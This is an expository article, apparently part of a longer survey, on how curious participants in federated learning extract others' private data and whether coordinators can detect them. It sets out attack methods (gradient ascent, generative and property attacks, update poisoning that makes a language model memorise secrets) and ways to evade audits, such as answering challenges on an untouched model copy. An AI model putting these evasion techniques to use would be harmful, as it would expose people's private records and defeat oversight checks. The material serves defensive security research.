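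This cryptographic standard does not rule out hospital A's subtraction. The result in collaborative training is the new global model, which even a perfectly trustworthy third party would give to hospital A. Secure aggregation can therefore meet the standard and still leave the subtraction possible.

Canetti and colleagues also explain why they don't rely on participants to delete data. Even if nobody can modify the program, someone can attach a device that copies all the memory it uses. Ordinary computers often keep such data by accident, because many operating systems release memory without erasing it.

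In another of their examples, a party must choose a random number $r$. It secretly chooses a random $s$ instead and announces $r = f(s)$, where $f$ is a one-way permutation, a rule that reshuffles the possible values and nobody can practically reverse. The announced number is perfectly random, so no test on it can reveal the trick, but the party knows $s$, which an honest party could not have worked out from $r$.

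Canetti and colleagues call a party "honest-looking" if it deviates internally in ways that no external test can detect. *Secure computation with honest-looking parties* (1999) starts from the observation that such a party can deviate "with impunity" and presents a protocol that remains secure even if every party behaves this way, assuming secure communication channels and one-way functions.

Some cryptographic protocols aim to catch cheating. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2009) considers parties that are willing to cheat but do not want to be caught. A protocol can deter them by exposing deviations with high enough probability. Hospital A's passive attack follows the protocol, so there is no deviation to expose.

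### From "impossible" to "hard"

In Enthoven and Al-Ars's table of attacks, all the passive privacy attacks are run by a server, and the only privacy attack by a participant is active. Later papers also describe passive attacks by participants. Kerkouche and colleagues call their attack "completely passive and undetectable", whether a server or a participant runs it. The attacker needs only the global models and a list of who took part in each round.

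This attack exploits changes in who takes part from round to round. Suppose the attacker computes a score from each combined update, and that score is the sum of the participants' individual scores. If B and C together score 5, B and D score 7, and C and D score 8, then B's score must be 2, C's 3 and D's 5. Real scores vary between rounds, so the attacker has to estimate them statistically from many rounds. In this way, a passive attacker can trace information to a particular participant, which it cannot do if the same three hospitals take part every time.

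Other papers make more cautious claims. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai et al., 2024) calls passive membership inference by a participant "challenging to detect" because it does not affect the model during training. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes passive eavesdropping as hard to detect for a similar reason. Kuehne-Schlinkert reports the prevailing view that nobody can detect passive inference within the unmodified protocol, and concludes after testing an audit that robust detection "remains open".

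An attack that slows the replies or otherwise disturbs the transcript is hard to detect, but a better test or more rounds might succeed. If the transcript has exactly the same distribution with or without the attack, a better test cannot help, and the coordinator needs a different kind of evidence.

### When the server is the attacker

Participants can more easily defend themselves against a malicious server that alters the global model to make their updates more revealing, because the server has to send them the altered model and they can examine it before training. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) shows that some of these attacks fail easily. If the server inserts an extra layer, common software either reports an error or ignores the layer. Other attacks set the model's image filters to pass the picture through almost unchanged, which a participant can spot by checking whether one number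 in a filter is much larger than the rest.

An attack that has to change a message can be detected, but detection is not guaranteed. In the SEER attack, the server trains the altered model instead of editing it by hand, so the parameters look natural and simple checks miss it. Wang and Li argue that SEER depends on conditions uncommon in practice, including a single local training step. In *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) examined SEER and three other advanced attacks. They report that participants can detect these attacks without changing the protocol, by looking for improbable patterns in the parameters and unusual behaviour of the error and gradients during training.

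These checks work only against a server that tampers. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) treats tampering as a separate threat for this reason and studies servers that send the correct model and analyse the updates they receive. Participants cannot detect such a server from the models it sends, because an honest server would send the same models.

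## When does an attack change what the participant sends, and can the coordinator notice?

The coordinator cannot detect a passive attacker from the transcript, but that attacker learns only what the training reveals anyway. An attacker can try to learn more by altering its own updates to provoke a response from the other participants.

Suppose hospital A sends +0.7 instead of its honest +0.4, while B and C send −0.2 and +0.7 as before. The average rises from 0.3 to 0.4, and the next global model is 10.4 instead of 10.3. B and C start the next round from 10.4, and their training pulls the parameter back by an amount that depends on their own patients' records. Hospital A can learn something about those records from the size of that change. But hospital A has put a false number in the transcript, so a test could in principle detect the attack.

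### Three early designs

The first active attacks by participants date from 2017 and 2018. Researchers tested them on small classifiers, mostly for images, so the results are dated, but attackers still use the same basic method of provoking a response.

*Deep Models Under the GAN* (Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz, 2017) describes an attacker that has no images of some class and wants to know what another participant's images of that class look like. The attacker copies the current global model and trains a generator to produce images that the copy assigns to that class. The paper compares the generator to a police artist who draws a suspect from a witness's description without seeing the face.

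Up to this point the attack is passive, because the generator does not affect the update. The attacker then gives the generated images a false label, trains its local model on them together with its own data, and uploads the result. In the next round, the victim's training has to separate the victim's real images from the mislabelled imitations, which puts finer detail about the real images into the shared model. The attacker uses this detail to improve the generator. Hitaj and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits and on 400 photos of 40 people's faces.

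This attacker appears to the other participants to follow the protocol. It takes its turns, uploads the agreed number of parameters and adds whatever noise the protocol requires. Hitaj and colleagues also expected the attack to work under secure aggregation, because it needs only a shared model that has learned its task. They point out that Google's security analysis treated the server as the adversary and did not consider one participant attacking another.

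Melis and colleagues object that the generator recovers typical members of a class rather than training records. The images resemble the victim's data only if all members of the class look alike, such as pictures of the digit 9 or photos of a single person. On a gender classifier, the same method produced a generic female face, which did not reveal whether a particular woman's photo was in the training data. The attack also assumes that one participant holds all the data of the targeted class, and they knew of no real deployment like that.

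Hitaj and colleagues concede that an attacker who generates standard medical records may learn nothing of interest. But if the victim's patients all have cancer, the generated records would describe invented patients who all have cancer. This reveals a fact about the victim's data but no actual patient's record, so the attack is closer to property inference than to reconstruction.

Melis and colleagues' own active attack adds a second training objective. The attacker attaches a property classifier to its copy of the model and trains the copy on both tasks at once. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the second task, the attacker minimises

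$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{property}}$$

and uploads the resulting update. With $\lambda = 0$ the attack is passive. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the shared model to separate data with the property from data without it, which makes the other participants' updates easier to tell apart. In a test with two participants, the shared model classified gender and the attacker tried to detect a batch in which half the photos showed a certain person. The attacker's AUC rose with the weight of the second task. Melis and colleagues used only passive attacks in larger groups, so they did not show how much one participant's second objective achieves when many others dilute it.

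Some papers still describe an attacker that adds a second training objective as honest-but-curious, because its messages have the proper form. Ordinary collaborative training lets each participant choose its training data, so an update from a second objective breaks no rule that the coordinator can check. The coordinator also lacks the data to work out which update honest training would have produced.

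Nasr and colleagues used gradient ascent, which means changing the parameters to increase the model's error on a chosen record. If the record is in another participant's training data, that participant's next round of training abruptly lowers the error. If nobody has the record, the error keeps rising as the attacker repeats the step.

With four participants and CIFAR-100, gradient ascent raised the attacker's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.7%. On the Texas hospital records, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.4%, and the gains in two further tests were 3.2 and 4.0 points. Each test of the active attack used only 200 target records, so chance could easily shift an accuracy by about three points. None of the gains is convincing by itself, but accuracy rose in all four tests.

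*Find a Scapegoat*, a later comparison, found a much larger gain. When participants held similar data, gradient ascent reached 82.6% on the Texas records, against 64.3% for a passive attack. Both figures come from the attack's best round. A real attacker would not know which round that was, so it would do somewhat worse.

### Secrets from a language model

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a far more effective active attack on language models. Ten participants trained a model together, and one tried to extract 100 secrets from the others' data. The secrets were made up but had the form of real ones, such as social security numbers. The attacker knew what sort of record contained them but had never seen the secrets. Its updates made the global model much more likely to memorise the secrets when the honest participants trained on their own records.

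Al Mamun and colleagues counted a secret as extracted if the finished model, given the text that preceded it, assigned it a probability above 50%. At that probability, an attacker needs only a few tries. By this measure, the attacker extracted 83 to 100% of the secrets, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 7% without the attack. The attack worked on all nine models, which ranged from 82 million to 13 billion parameters.

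The attack had little effect on the models' performance. Al Mamun and colleagues ran six standard tests of reasoning and general knowledge, and for eight of the nine models the average score changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The average for the ninth, Llama 3.2 1B, fell from 52.8% to 49.0%, so their description of performance as essentially identical is too generous for that model. Even that drop would be hard for a coordinator to interpret, because a coordinator has only the run that took place, while Al Mamun and colleagues could compare complete training runs with and without the attack.

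### Comparing the updates with one another

Most methods for inspecting updates come from research on sabotage. Some try to identify bad updates. Others, called robust aggregation, combine the updates in a way that limits the effect of a few bad ones.

A method called Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the $N - f - 2$ nearest other updates, where $N$ is the number of participants and $f$ is the maximum number the coordinator assumes are malicious. A variant called m-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores.

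Take six hospitals with equal numbers of records and one suspected attacker, so that each score uses the three nearest updates. B, C, D and E send 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. F is a children's hospital with unusual patients, and its honest update is 1.2. Hospital A's honest update would be 0.4. Suppose first that A is a crude saboteur and sends 3.0. Its nearest neighbours are F, E and D, at distances of 1.8, 2.4 and 2.5, so its score is

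$$1.8^2 + 2.4^2 + 2.5^2 = 15.25$$

If A is instead curious and sends 0.7, its distances to E, D and C are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the score is only 0.21.

| Hospital | Update | Score if A sends 3.0 | Score if A sends 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (attacker) | 3.0 or 0.7 | 15.25 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| F (children's hospital) | 1.2 | 1.66 | 1.10 |

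The test easily finds the saboteur. But if A sends 0.7, a coordinator that discards the update with the highest score removes the children's hospital and keeps the attacker, whose update looks more normal than hospital B's. Real updates have millions of parameters, and the method adds up the squared differences over all of them, so small changes made for an attack can disappear among the ordinary differences between hospitals.

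Al Mamun and colleagues saw the same result with their attack on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. When they set m-Krum to keep seven of the ten updates, it kept the attacker's. Even when they set it to keep only three, it kept the attacker's update and discarded honest participants' updates instead.

Medians and trimmed means work on one parameter at a time. For a median, the coordinator takes the middle value (or the average of the middle two), and for a trimmed mean, it drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

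| | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sends its honest 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A sends 3.0 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| A sends 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Both methods greatly reduce the effect of a value of 3.0. They don't help against 0.7, which moves the median by 0.10 but the plain average by only 0.05. Neither method identifies a suspect, because each parameter has some hospital with the highest value, usually for an innocent reason.

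*Find a Scapegoat* tested both against gradient ascent on the Texas records, with participants that held similar data. The attacker's accuracy was 82.6% with plain averaging, 82.0% with the median and 81.0% with the trimmed mean. It rose to 86.3% with Multi-Krum, a distance test like the one above, possibly because the test discarded some honest updates and so gave the attacker's update more weight in the average.

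### Comparing the updates with a reference

A coordinator that has suitable records can train on them and check whether each participant's update points in roughly the same direction as its own update. Participants cannot influence this reference. But a coordinator of hospitals often has no patient records, and a reference based on one hospital's patients would be a poor standard for a children's hospital.

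The coordinator can also compare each update with those of the whole group. AlignIns, a 2025 method, measures how well each update's direction agrees with the group's overall direction and rejects updates with an unusual degree of agreement. In Al Mamun and colleagues' test, it caught the attacker and rejected no honest participant.

Two other methods did worse in the same test. FreqFed converts each update into frequency components and groups similar updates together. It put the attacker in the same group as everyone else. Mesas applies a series of statistical tests and distance measures. It filtered out the attacker in every round but also rejected several honest participants each time, which made the global model worse.

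AlignIns's success shows that a coordinator can sometimes detect an attack that hardly affects the model's performance. But Al Mamun and colleagues tested the defences under favourable conditions. They used one small model trained on one public collection of text, so the honest participants probably had much more in common than hospitals do. They also did not report a test in which the attacker adapted its updates to evade AlignIns.

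### Checking the model's accuracy

The coordinator can also test the model on records that nobody used for training, as many coordinators already do to decide when to stop training. To look for attackers, it can compare the model's accuracy with and without a particular participant's update and reject the update if it lowers accuracy.

Checking accuracy works against a saboteur, who wants it to fall, but a curious participant usually wants the shared model to be accurate. Hitaj and colleagues' generator, for example, improves only as long as the shared model does, so the attacker has as much reason as the coordinator to keep the model accurate. Al Mamun and colleagues ran a thorough check of this kind using six standard tests, which showed almost nothing for most of the models.

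An accuracy check can make the coordinator suspect the wrong participant. Hospital F treats children, so its update may lower the model's accuracy on records from ordinary hospitals. The group may have invited F to join so that the model would work for children too.

### What the coordinator would need to know

An active attack changes the distribution of the transcripts, so the total variation distance between the honest and attacking distributions is above zero and a useful test may exist. The coordinator can examine millions of parameters, so that test could in principle be very good. To find it, the coordinator needs to know how honest updates from hospital A would be distributed. The other hospitals' updates are only a rough guide, because their patients differ. Hospital A's own earlier updates are a better guide, but they don't help if it has been attacking since the first round.

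The coordinator would also have to rule out innocent causes. Hospital A's update might look odd because of a data-entry error or a new scanner. An honest participant with badly labelled images could send an update much like the one Hitaj and colleagues' attacker sends. A coordinator can leave an odd update out of the average without proof, but it needs better evidence before it expels a hospital or accuses it of breaking a contract.

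Researchers have also designed attacks to pass these tests. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* reports that attackers with only partial knowledge can defeat Krum, medians and trimmed means.

Secure aggregation hides most of the evidence from the coordinator. In the example with six hospitals, the coordinator would receive only a total of 3.5 when A sends 0.7, and could not tell that the honest total was 3.2. It could not calculate distances, medians or directions, and it could check the accuracy of only the combined model. The group must therefore choose between hiding each hospital's update from the coordinator and letting the coordinator look for altered ones, unless it adopts more elaborate cryptography that can test an update without revealing it. A coordinator that keeps secure aggregation could also look for evidence outside the updates, for instance by giving each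 participant a test computation.

### A filter tested against membership inference

According to *Find a Scapegoat*, defences against malicious participants mainly try to prevent damage to the model and largely overlook membership inference. The paper proposes a filter to counter membership inference, called Angular Trimmed-mean. The coordinator measures the angle between every pair of updates. It then discards a fixed number of updates with the largest average angles to the others and averages the rest.

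The paper tested the filter on participants with similar data and on participants with differing data. In the second case, each participant belonged to a group associated with one class, such as one kind of picture, and each record had a 50% chance of going to the group for its class. The table shows the share of correct membership judgments from gradient ascent in its best round.

| Records | Similar data: plain average | Similar data: filter | Different data: plain average | Different data: filter |
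|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 82.6% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 72.7% | 65.1% | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| STL10 pictures | 80.7% | 73.0% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| FER2013 faces | 82.3% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 71.3% |

When participants had similar data, the filter lowered the attacker's accuracy by 6 to 9 points. When their data differed, the filter helped less on all four datasets. The improvement shrank to 1.3 points on the Texas records, and on CIFAR-10 the attack did slightly better with the filter than without it. Differences of about a point may be chance, but the overall pattern fits how the filter works. When honest participants have different data, their updates point in different directions, so an attacker's update stands out less.

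Participants with different data also have the most to gain from training together. If all the hospitals had similar patients, they would mainly gain more records, whereas a hospital with unusual patients adds kinds of cases that the others lack.

Even in the favourable case, an active attacker on the Texas records was right 76.6% of the time with the filter in place, compared with 64.3% for a passive attacker facing no defence. The filter reduces the benefit of an active attack but doesn't remove it, so an attacker that doesn't fear exposure would still choose to interfere.

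The filter is unlikely to expose an attacking hospital because it discards the same number of updates in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. A discarded update is therefore weak evidence against the hospital that sent it. The paper measures how well the attack still works and whether the global model stays accurate. To decide whether to expel a hospital, a coordinator would need the filter's true-positive and false-positive rates, measured over many rounds and with participants as varied as real hospitals.

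### When the parties exchange intermediate values

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people. *URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that knows its customers' spending and a finance company that knows their investments. Each party runs its own part of the model on its own columns of data and sends the intermediate values, a list of numbers for each customer, to a party that holds the correct answers and the top part of the model. That party computes the error and sends back gradients, which the others use to improve their parts. In the basic form of split learning, one party holds all the input data and another holds the answers.

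The party with the answers is then both a participant and a kind of coordinator, and is the most likely attacker. It receives values computed from individual customers' records without averaging across participants. It can also send back false gradients that train the victims' parts of the model to reveal more. The victims have to detect the attack from the gradients they receive.

Yao and colleagues describe two detectors. With SplitGuard, the victims occasionally send a batch with random labels. If the other party is training on the agreed task, the gradients for that batch should differ clearly from the usual ones. Gradient Scrutinizer relies on honest training producing more similar gradients for two records with the same label than for two records with different labels. Yao and colleagues' own attack evaded the existing detectors by sending false gradients that closely resemble honest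 ones.

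## Can the coordinator expose an attacker by sending test questions and timing the replies?

Inspecting updates is difficult because the coordinator does not know what an honest update from hospital A would look like. It can instead ask a question whose answer it can work out for itself. In October 2026 Kuehne-Schlinkert, of the Hamburg company Katulu, tested a challenge-response audit in which each participant has to compute something with the global model it has just received. A wrong answer suggests that the participant has altered its copy of the model, and a slow answer suggests that it has been doing extra work. This is the most direct experiment so far on catching curious participants, and no other group seems to have repeated it.

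### A question with a known answer

The coordinator keeps a secret number, the seed. In each round it joins the seed to the round number and applies SHA-256, a standard hash function. The result is a short string that looks random and changes completely if either number changes. The coordinator uses this string to pick 16 records, called the challenge batch, and computes the gradient of the global model's error on them. It then sends the model and the challenge to the participants. Each participant computes the same gradient and returns a condensed version of it with its usual update.

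Suppose the hospitals' model predicts a test result by multiplying a patient's dose $x$ by a single parameter $w$, which is now 10.3. If the true result is $y$ and the error is $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$, the gradient is $(wx - y)x$. The coordinator sends data for an invented patient with a dose of 2 and a result of 20. The correct gradient is (20.6 − 20) × 2 = 1.2. If hospital A has changed its copy of the parameter to 10.5 during an attack, it will answer (21 − 20) × 2 = 2.0.

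The challenge stays secret only until the coordinator sends it, but that is enough to stop participants from preparing answers in advance.

The audit avoids two weaknesses of the tests on updates. It works under secure aggregation, because the coordinator does not need to read any update and the reply contains nothing about the participant's own data. Colluding attackers also cannot shift the standard, because each reply is compared with the coordinator's own answer rather than with the other replies.

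### Honest answers that do not match

Sending a hash of a large model's gradient would avoid sending millions of numbers, but hashes from honest machines would not match because the machines do not produce exactly the same gradient. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, on a machine that keeps four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of language models, lists several causes of such differences, including software versions, the type of graphics processor and the amount of work it handles at once.

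A difference in the last digit of one number gives a completely different hash. Kuehne-Schlinkert compared two Apple laptops and two Linux servers that had different types of processor. The exact hashes differed for every pair of machines that were not alike.

The audit therefore uses a more tolerant fingerprint:

1. Take the average size of the numbers in the gradient, ignoring their signs. One percent of this average is the step.
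2. Round every number in the gradient to a whole number of steps.
3. Divide the rounded numbers into blocks of 256 and hash each block.
4. Compare the hashes with the coordinator's, and flag the participant if more than 5% of the blocks differ.

If the average size is 0.50, the step is 0.005, and both 0.1234 and 0.1234001 round to 25 steps. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change the step counts, because the step grows in proportion. But some differences remain after rounding. A number just below 0.1225 rounds to 24 steps and a number just above it rounds to 25. One such number is enough to change the hash of its block, so the audit tolerates a few mismatched blocks.

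| Comparison | Share of blocks that differ |
|---|---|
| Same processor type and operating system | 0.4% |
| Different operating system only | 2.1% |
| Different processor type only | 2.5% |
| Both different | 3.2% |
| Tolerance | 5% |
| Attackers in the main experiment | 65% or more |
| Graphics processor against ordinary processor | 1.6% to 86.8% |

The differences in gradients between ordinary processors come from the type of machine and its software, not from chance. Two servers of the same type on different continents produced byte-identical gradients. With another version of a software library, two of the four test machines also produced identical gradients. A software upgrade at one hospital could therefore create or remove a mismatch.

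Graphics processors are a bigger problem, because at the top of their range an honest reply looks just like an attack. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives two reasons why these chips produce different results. Their software orders the additions differently depending on the chip and the size of the task. The circuits that multiply matrices also round differently between generations, and they often cut their inputs to about three decimal digits even when the program nominally uses more.

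Kuehne-Schlinkert therefore requires participants to answer on an ordinary processor, which is a small burden for 16 records. A participant that blames a mismatch on its graphics processor has broken this rule, and the audit treats the mismatch as tampering.

This restriction may not be permanent. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of language models' outputs across four types of NVIDIA chip, but only for running models, not for computing gradients. *TAO* (2025) accepts approximate matches, but it sets a separate tolerance for each kind of operation rather than one for the final result.

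### A margin that shrinks with the sample

The largest network in Kuehne-Schlinkert's tests has 26.3 million parameters, divided into 102,601 blocks. A reply containing a hash for every block would take 1.74 MB. The coordinator can instead ask for the hashes of 256 randomly chosen blocks, which reduces the reply to 4.35 kB and the coordinator's work from 231 to 32 milliseconds per round. The coordinator does this work once per round, regardless of the number of participants.

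Random samples vary, though, and the worst honest pair of machines already differed on 3.2% of blocks, against a tolerance of 5%. At that rate, a sample of 256 blocks from an honest participant would contain about eight mismatches on average. The chance of thirteen or more, which would exceed the tolerance, is about 7% in each round. Over 12 rounds, the coordinator would have a 59% chance of flagging the honest participant at least once, and the audit's rules treat a single mismatch as proof of tampering.

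Kuehne-Schlinkert's experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated participants all ran on one computer and their fingerprints matched perfectly. An easy fix is to use ten times as many blocks, which would make such false alarms extremely rare, and the reply would still be only about 44 kB.

### Forty-eight attackers out of forty-eight

In the main experiment, five participants trained an image classifier with 2.2 million parameters on 1,500 pictures from CIFAR-10 for 12 rounds. One or two of them were active attackers, using either gradient ascent or a generative attack based on the one by Hitaj and colleagues. Kuehne-Schlinkert ran each combination with eight random seeds, for a total of 48 attackers. The fingerprints exposed all of them and flagged no honest participants.

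The fingerprints also exposed all 48 attackers in a test on industrial data. Five sites trained a network for 30 rounds to recognise defective products from 14 measurements. The network had 26.3 million parameters but only 1,950 training records, so it could not be expected to learn anything general about defects. This hardly matters for the audit, which checks only whether a participant used the right model, and a network about a hundredth of the size gave the same result. The data are confidential, so outsiders can repeat only the CIFAR-10 experiment, for which the code is public. In further runs with up to 50 participants, of whom up to 40% were attackers, the fingerprints again exposed every attacker.

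These large counts provide little independent evidence. A fingerprint depends only on the model and the challenge, so a run with a new seed largely repeats the last one. The experiments show that two attack programs, which both alter the model before answering the challenge, change the gradient far more than differences between honest machines do.

Kuehne-Schlinkert also tested whether an attacker could alter the model and still return the right answer. On a small network, an attack that kept 1.9% of its normal effectiveness still changed 74% of the rounded numbers. This is good evidence that an attacker can't forge the answer with a heavily altered model. Kuehne-Schlinkert concedes that an attack confined to a few parts of the network might still stay below the 5% tolerance, and the experiments did not include such an attack.

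### Spies labelled as saboteurs

The audit also tries to distinguish spies from saboteurs. If a participant is unusually slow in at least two rounds, the audit labels it a spy. If its fingerprint is wrong but it is not persistently slow, the label is saboteur. The audit caught 16 generative attackers but labelled 15 of them saboteurs, because their extra work was too quick to stand out.

This error matters in a group bound by contracts because the coordinator would accuse hospital A of trying to ruin a model that the hospital wanted to keep accurate. A wrong fingerprint supports only the conclusion that the hospital did not answer with the model it was sent. A damaged download or a program that loaded the previous round's model by mistake could produce the same result.

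The audit does not check the update either. Hospital A can answer the challenge correctly and then send +0.7 instead of its true +0.4. Kuehne-Schlinkert describes an attacker that adds a disturbance to its update at right angles to the group's previous average update. This attacker passes the audit automatically because the disturbance does not affect the challenge gradient.

### What the reply times revealed

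A passive attacker has no reason to alter the model, so its fingerprint is correct and only the timing might expose the attacker. Kuehne-Schlinkert tested a participant that runs a membership inference attack during the round. Before replying, the participant computes the gradient for each record of interest and compares its direction with that of the last average update, which takes time.

The audit scores how unusual a reply time $\lambda$ is by

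$$z = \frac{0.6745\,(\lambda - \text{median})}{\text{MAD}}$$

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the reply times from their own median. The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. In the main tests, the audit counted a score above 2.5 as suspicious and labeled a participant a spy after two suspicious rounds.

The median and the MAD can come from the whole group's replies in that round or from the participant's own earlier replies. In quiet conditions, the group comparison caught the passive attacker every time, with no false alarms. The comparison with the participant's own history never caught it, because the attacker had attacked in every round and its history already included the delay. A participant that began attacking halfway through might stand out against its own history for a while, but the tests did not cover that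 case.

Even the group comparison misses attacks that add little computation. To avoid dividing by a number close to zero, the audit never uses a MAD below 10% of the median reply time. A participant must therefore take at least 37% longer than the median to reply before it reaches a score of 2.5, because 2.5 × 0.1 / 0.6745 is 0.37. Melis and colleagues' property attack needs two extra gradients per round, which adds about 1% to the computation in a round with 240 training steps.

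Kuehne-Schlinkert then added simulated jitter (random variation in network delay) to reply times from the industrial test, where rounds lasted about 854 milliseconds.

| Simulated jitter | Honest participants that the group comparison flagged |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 ms | None |
| 200 ms | 50% |
| 400 ms | 78% |

With 200 milliseconds of jitter, the comparison with each participant's own history wrongly flagged 48% of honest participants and still missed the attacker. On CIFAR-10, where a round took 112 milliseconds, the group comparison's false-positive rate exceeded 65% with jitter of 50 to 200 milliseconds. The 37% rule helps explain this, because it amounts to 317 milliseconds in the longer rounds but only about 42 in the shorter ones, which ordinary network delays can easily exceed.

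Real connections were much steadier than the simulated ones. Kuehne-Schlinkert measured delays 300 times on a link from Europe to North America and 300 times on a link to Australia. The median delays were 109 and 310 milliseconds, but the MAD was only about 2.5 milliseconds on both. Jitter of 200 milliseconds is therefore probably not typical between organisations, and the highest false-positive rates may rarely occur in practice.

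A steady delay can still cause false alarms. Kuehne-Schlinkert argues that the median cancels out a constant delay, but this is true only if the whole group shares the delay. If an Australian hospital joins a European group, it will reply perhaps 300 milliseconds later than the others in every round. The group comparison cannot distinguish this from 300 milliseconds of extra work, and in short rounds it would flag the hospital every time. The coordinator could measure each link's usual delay and subtract it, but it would also have to allow for differences in the hospitals' computing speed.

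The false alarms also varied when Kuehne-Schlinkert repeated the same experiments six times on an idle computer, with the same seeds and settings. With five participants, the comparison with each participant's own history flagged between zero and four of 16 honest ones. With 20 participants, it flagged between six and 18 of 64, and the group comparison flagged between three and eight. The fingerprints were identical to the last bit in every run.

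All the simulated participants shared one computer and competed for its processor, which probably exaggerated this variation. But a hospital's computer also has other work to do. A coordinator that tested its timing rule once, saw no false alarms and put the rule into a contract could get quite different results the following week.

The coordinator could instead ask each participant how much processor time it had used, which would exclude network delays. But the participant's own machine would supply the figure, so an attacker could falsify it. Kuehne-Schlinkert found that the audit also missed attackers that matched their reply time to the group's median or did their extra work separately.

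### Answering on an untouched copy

The audit checks only the copy of the model that a participant uses to answer the challenge, and hospital A can attack with a different copy. Kuehne-Schlinkert repeated the two active attacks, except that the attacker answered the challenge on an untouched copy of the global model and attacked with another copy. The audit caught none of the 48 attackers. Their fingerprints were identical to those of honest participants, so no tolerance could have separated them.

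Kuehne-Schlinkert rejects a simpler audit, in which participants report a hash of the model's parameters, because an attacker could compute the hash from a clean copy. An attacker could also answer the coordinator's test questions from a clean copy. Participants need the right model to answer, but they all receive it at the start of the round.

A programmer can make the extra copy with a single line of code, and for a network with 26.3 million parameters it takes up only about 105 MB of memory. Having to adapt standard attack software is a real obstacle for a careless or unskilled attacker, but a small one for an institution that can run a reconstruction attack.

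Training changes the model, so an honest participant must answer the challenge before it starts training or save a copy of the model first. An attacker that answers before training and then begins its attack has also done what the audit requires.

The generative attack that Hitaj and colleagues published in 2017 already works in roughly this way. It trains the generator against a replica of the model and leaves the replica unchanged. The attacker alters its local model only afterwards, when an honest participant would also be training. If the attacker answers the challenge as soon as the model arrives, its fingerprint will be correct. In Kuehne-Schlinkert's version, the attacker fails the audit because it alters the working model before answering.

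The 100% detection rate therefore applies only to generative attacks in which the attacker alters the model before answering. Among real attackers, the rate would depend on how many work in that order. If nine in ten answered on an untouched copy, the audit would catch at most one in ten. Nobody knows the true proportion, and attackers who learn about the audit can easily change the order.

Kuehne-Schlinkert concludes that the coordinator would need evidence about everything the participant's machines compute to catch such attackers, which might come from trusted hardware or a proof of training. In the meantime, the audit takes few resources and can find participants that are using the wrong model, whether they are careless attackers or honest hospitals with a software fault.

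### Questions about the participant's machine and data

Other researchers have proposed different questions, mostly to catch sabotage. In *FedChallenger* (Moyeen, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator asks each device for its processor speed, memory, fan speed, the size of its data folder, and hashes of randomly chosen data points. The device answers once when it joins, and the coordinator later repeats some of the questions and compares the answers. The coordinator multiplies the device's trust score by a fixed factor when an answer matches and divides it by the same factor when it doesn't. It excludes devices whose score falls too low.

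Sending test questions and timing the replies might reveal that someone has replaced a device or its data since it joined. It would not reveal a hospital that intended to spy from the beginning, because its machines and records would not have changed. The answers also come from the participant's own software, which can repeat the old values whatever the machine is doing. An honest hospital could be flagged by mistake, because its data folder grows as it admits new patients. Moyeen and colleagues simulated 100 participants on a single laptop and measured how accurate the shared model remained under sabotage, so their results do not show how often the questions would expose a spy.

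*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) aims to catch free-riders, participants that take the shared model without doing any training. During training, each participant teaches its part of the model to misclassify any picture that contains a private pattern. The coordinator can later ask a participant for a picture with its pattern and check that the model makes the expected mistake. In a test with three honest participants and two free-riders, the free-rider that reused an old model almost never produced the expected mistake. The other, which tried to forge a pattern, succeeded about 18.5% of the time. A curious hospital would pass this check because it does the training.

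### Making an untouched copy cost time

The untouched-copy problem also arises when testing computers for tampering. *Pioneer* (2005), by Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, describes a way to confirm over a network that a computer is running an unmodified checking program. A trusted computer sends a random number, which the checking program uses to compute a checksum over its own instructions. The trusted computer compares the reply with the correct checksum and the expected response time. A modified program can still produce the correct checksum by reading the original instructions from a clean copy elsewhere in memory, which Seshadri and colleagues call a memory copy attack.

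The checksum also depends on where the program is in memory, so an attacker that uses a copy has to correct for the wrong location in each of 2.5 million repetitions. The fastest version of this attack that the researchers devised needed an extra 0.6 processor cycles per repetition, which adds about half a millisecond to a calculation of roughly 49 milliseconds. In their experiments, the modified program always missed the deadline, but five of 60 honest replies at one of the two test sites were also late.

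A gradient does not depend on where the model is in memory. Hospital A gets the right answer as quickly from an untouched copy as from the original, so Kuehne-Schlinkert's challenge produces no delay like that half-millisecond.

Even a question that penalised copying would only work under conditions that a coordinator of hospitals cannot arrange. Seshadri and colleagues assume that the trusted computer knows the exact processor, clock speed and memory delay of the machine under test. Their two machines were on the same local network, where a message and its reply took less than 0.25 milliseconds. A longer calculation could compensate for a slower network, because the attacker's delay grows with every repetition. But the machine under test must also be unable to contact any other computer, since a faster one could compute the answer for it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest connecting the two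 machines directly by cable.

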